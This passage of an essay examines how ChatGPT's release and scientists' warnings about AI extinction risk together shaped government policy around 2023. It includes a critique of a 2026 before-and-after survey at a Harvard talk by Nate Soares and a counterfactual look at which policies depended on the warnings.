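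*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) used the same sentence to test the effect of a talk at Harvard University in March 2026. Nate Soares, who runs a research group that thinks superintelligence is likely to kill everyone, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed surveys before and after the event.

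The median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from about 50 to 70 per cent. Agreement with the extinction statement rose from 93 to 96 per cent, and strong agreement from 73 to 85 per cent. The talk affected newcomers most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the 10 self-described experts raised their estimates, and 2 lowered them.

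Soares's surveys of his audience suggest that a specialist can quickly change the minds of people who are new to the argument, as most officials were in 2023. But there was no control group, so some of the change might have come from answering the same questions twice or from wanting to agree with the speaker. Soares was also measuring the effect of his own talk, and the audience had chosen to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The surveys ended that evening, so nobody knows whether the new opinions lasted.

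The 93 per cent agreement at Harvard in 2026 probably had more to do with who came to the talk than with the date, since only about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same sentence in a 2024 survey. The gap between the 2026 figure and the 70 per cent in 2023 therefore does not show that public concern has grown.

### The product and the warnings together

Governments may not have responded as they did in 2023 to either ChatGPT or the warnings alone. On this view, ChatGPT made the warnings believable, because a machine that could hold a conversation made human-level AI seem less like science fiction. The scientists then told officials what ChatGPT meant.

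It makes four predictions that the record can test:

- Warnings should achieve little before people can see the technology for themselves. This fits 2015.
- A striking product without warnings should lead officials to act on the harms they can see. This fits the 16 weeks between ChatGPT's release and the pause letter, when Parliament's negotiators worked on audits and British ministers prepared a white paper with no new regulator.
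- When both are present, officials should take up the particular danger that the scientists describe. Downing Street first mentioned existential risk in May 2023.
- Once people get used to the product, warnings should lose force until AI does something new. This fits the contrast between October 2025 and September 2026.

Trump's behaviour fits the last prediction too. He called fears of an AI takeover a hoax, but he had earlier shown some support for a "kill switch" when AI's hacking abilities became a clear threat to the financial system, according to the Future of Life Institute.

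The fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone proposing this view today already knows what happened. Sixteen weeks is also a short time for a government to change policy, and GPT-4 came out only eight days before the pause letter. With a few more months, officials might have started to worry about loss of control without Hinton's warnings, since Britain had already acknowledged the long-term risk of AGI in 2021.

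If the two causes depended on each other, nobody can divide the credit between them, just as nobody can divide a field's area between its length and its width. But it still makes sense to ask which parts of the response would not have happened without the scientists' warnings.

Without the warnings, governments would still have paid attention to AI, though probably less to the risk of extinction. Leaders' endorsements of that concern would have been affected most, since Sunak and von der Leyen would have had no scientists' statement to quote, and raising the subject would have been much riskier politically. Britain would probably have kept the taskforce it already had, but might not have turned it into an institute for testing AI for dangerous abilities. Binding rules would have changed least, because the EU was already going to regulate general-purpose models and Biden's aides were already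 working on AI. The duties most likely to have been left out are those aimed at loss of control, and perhaps those on biological weapons.
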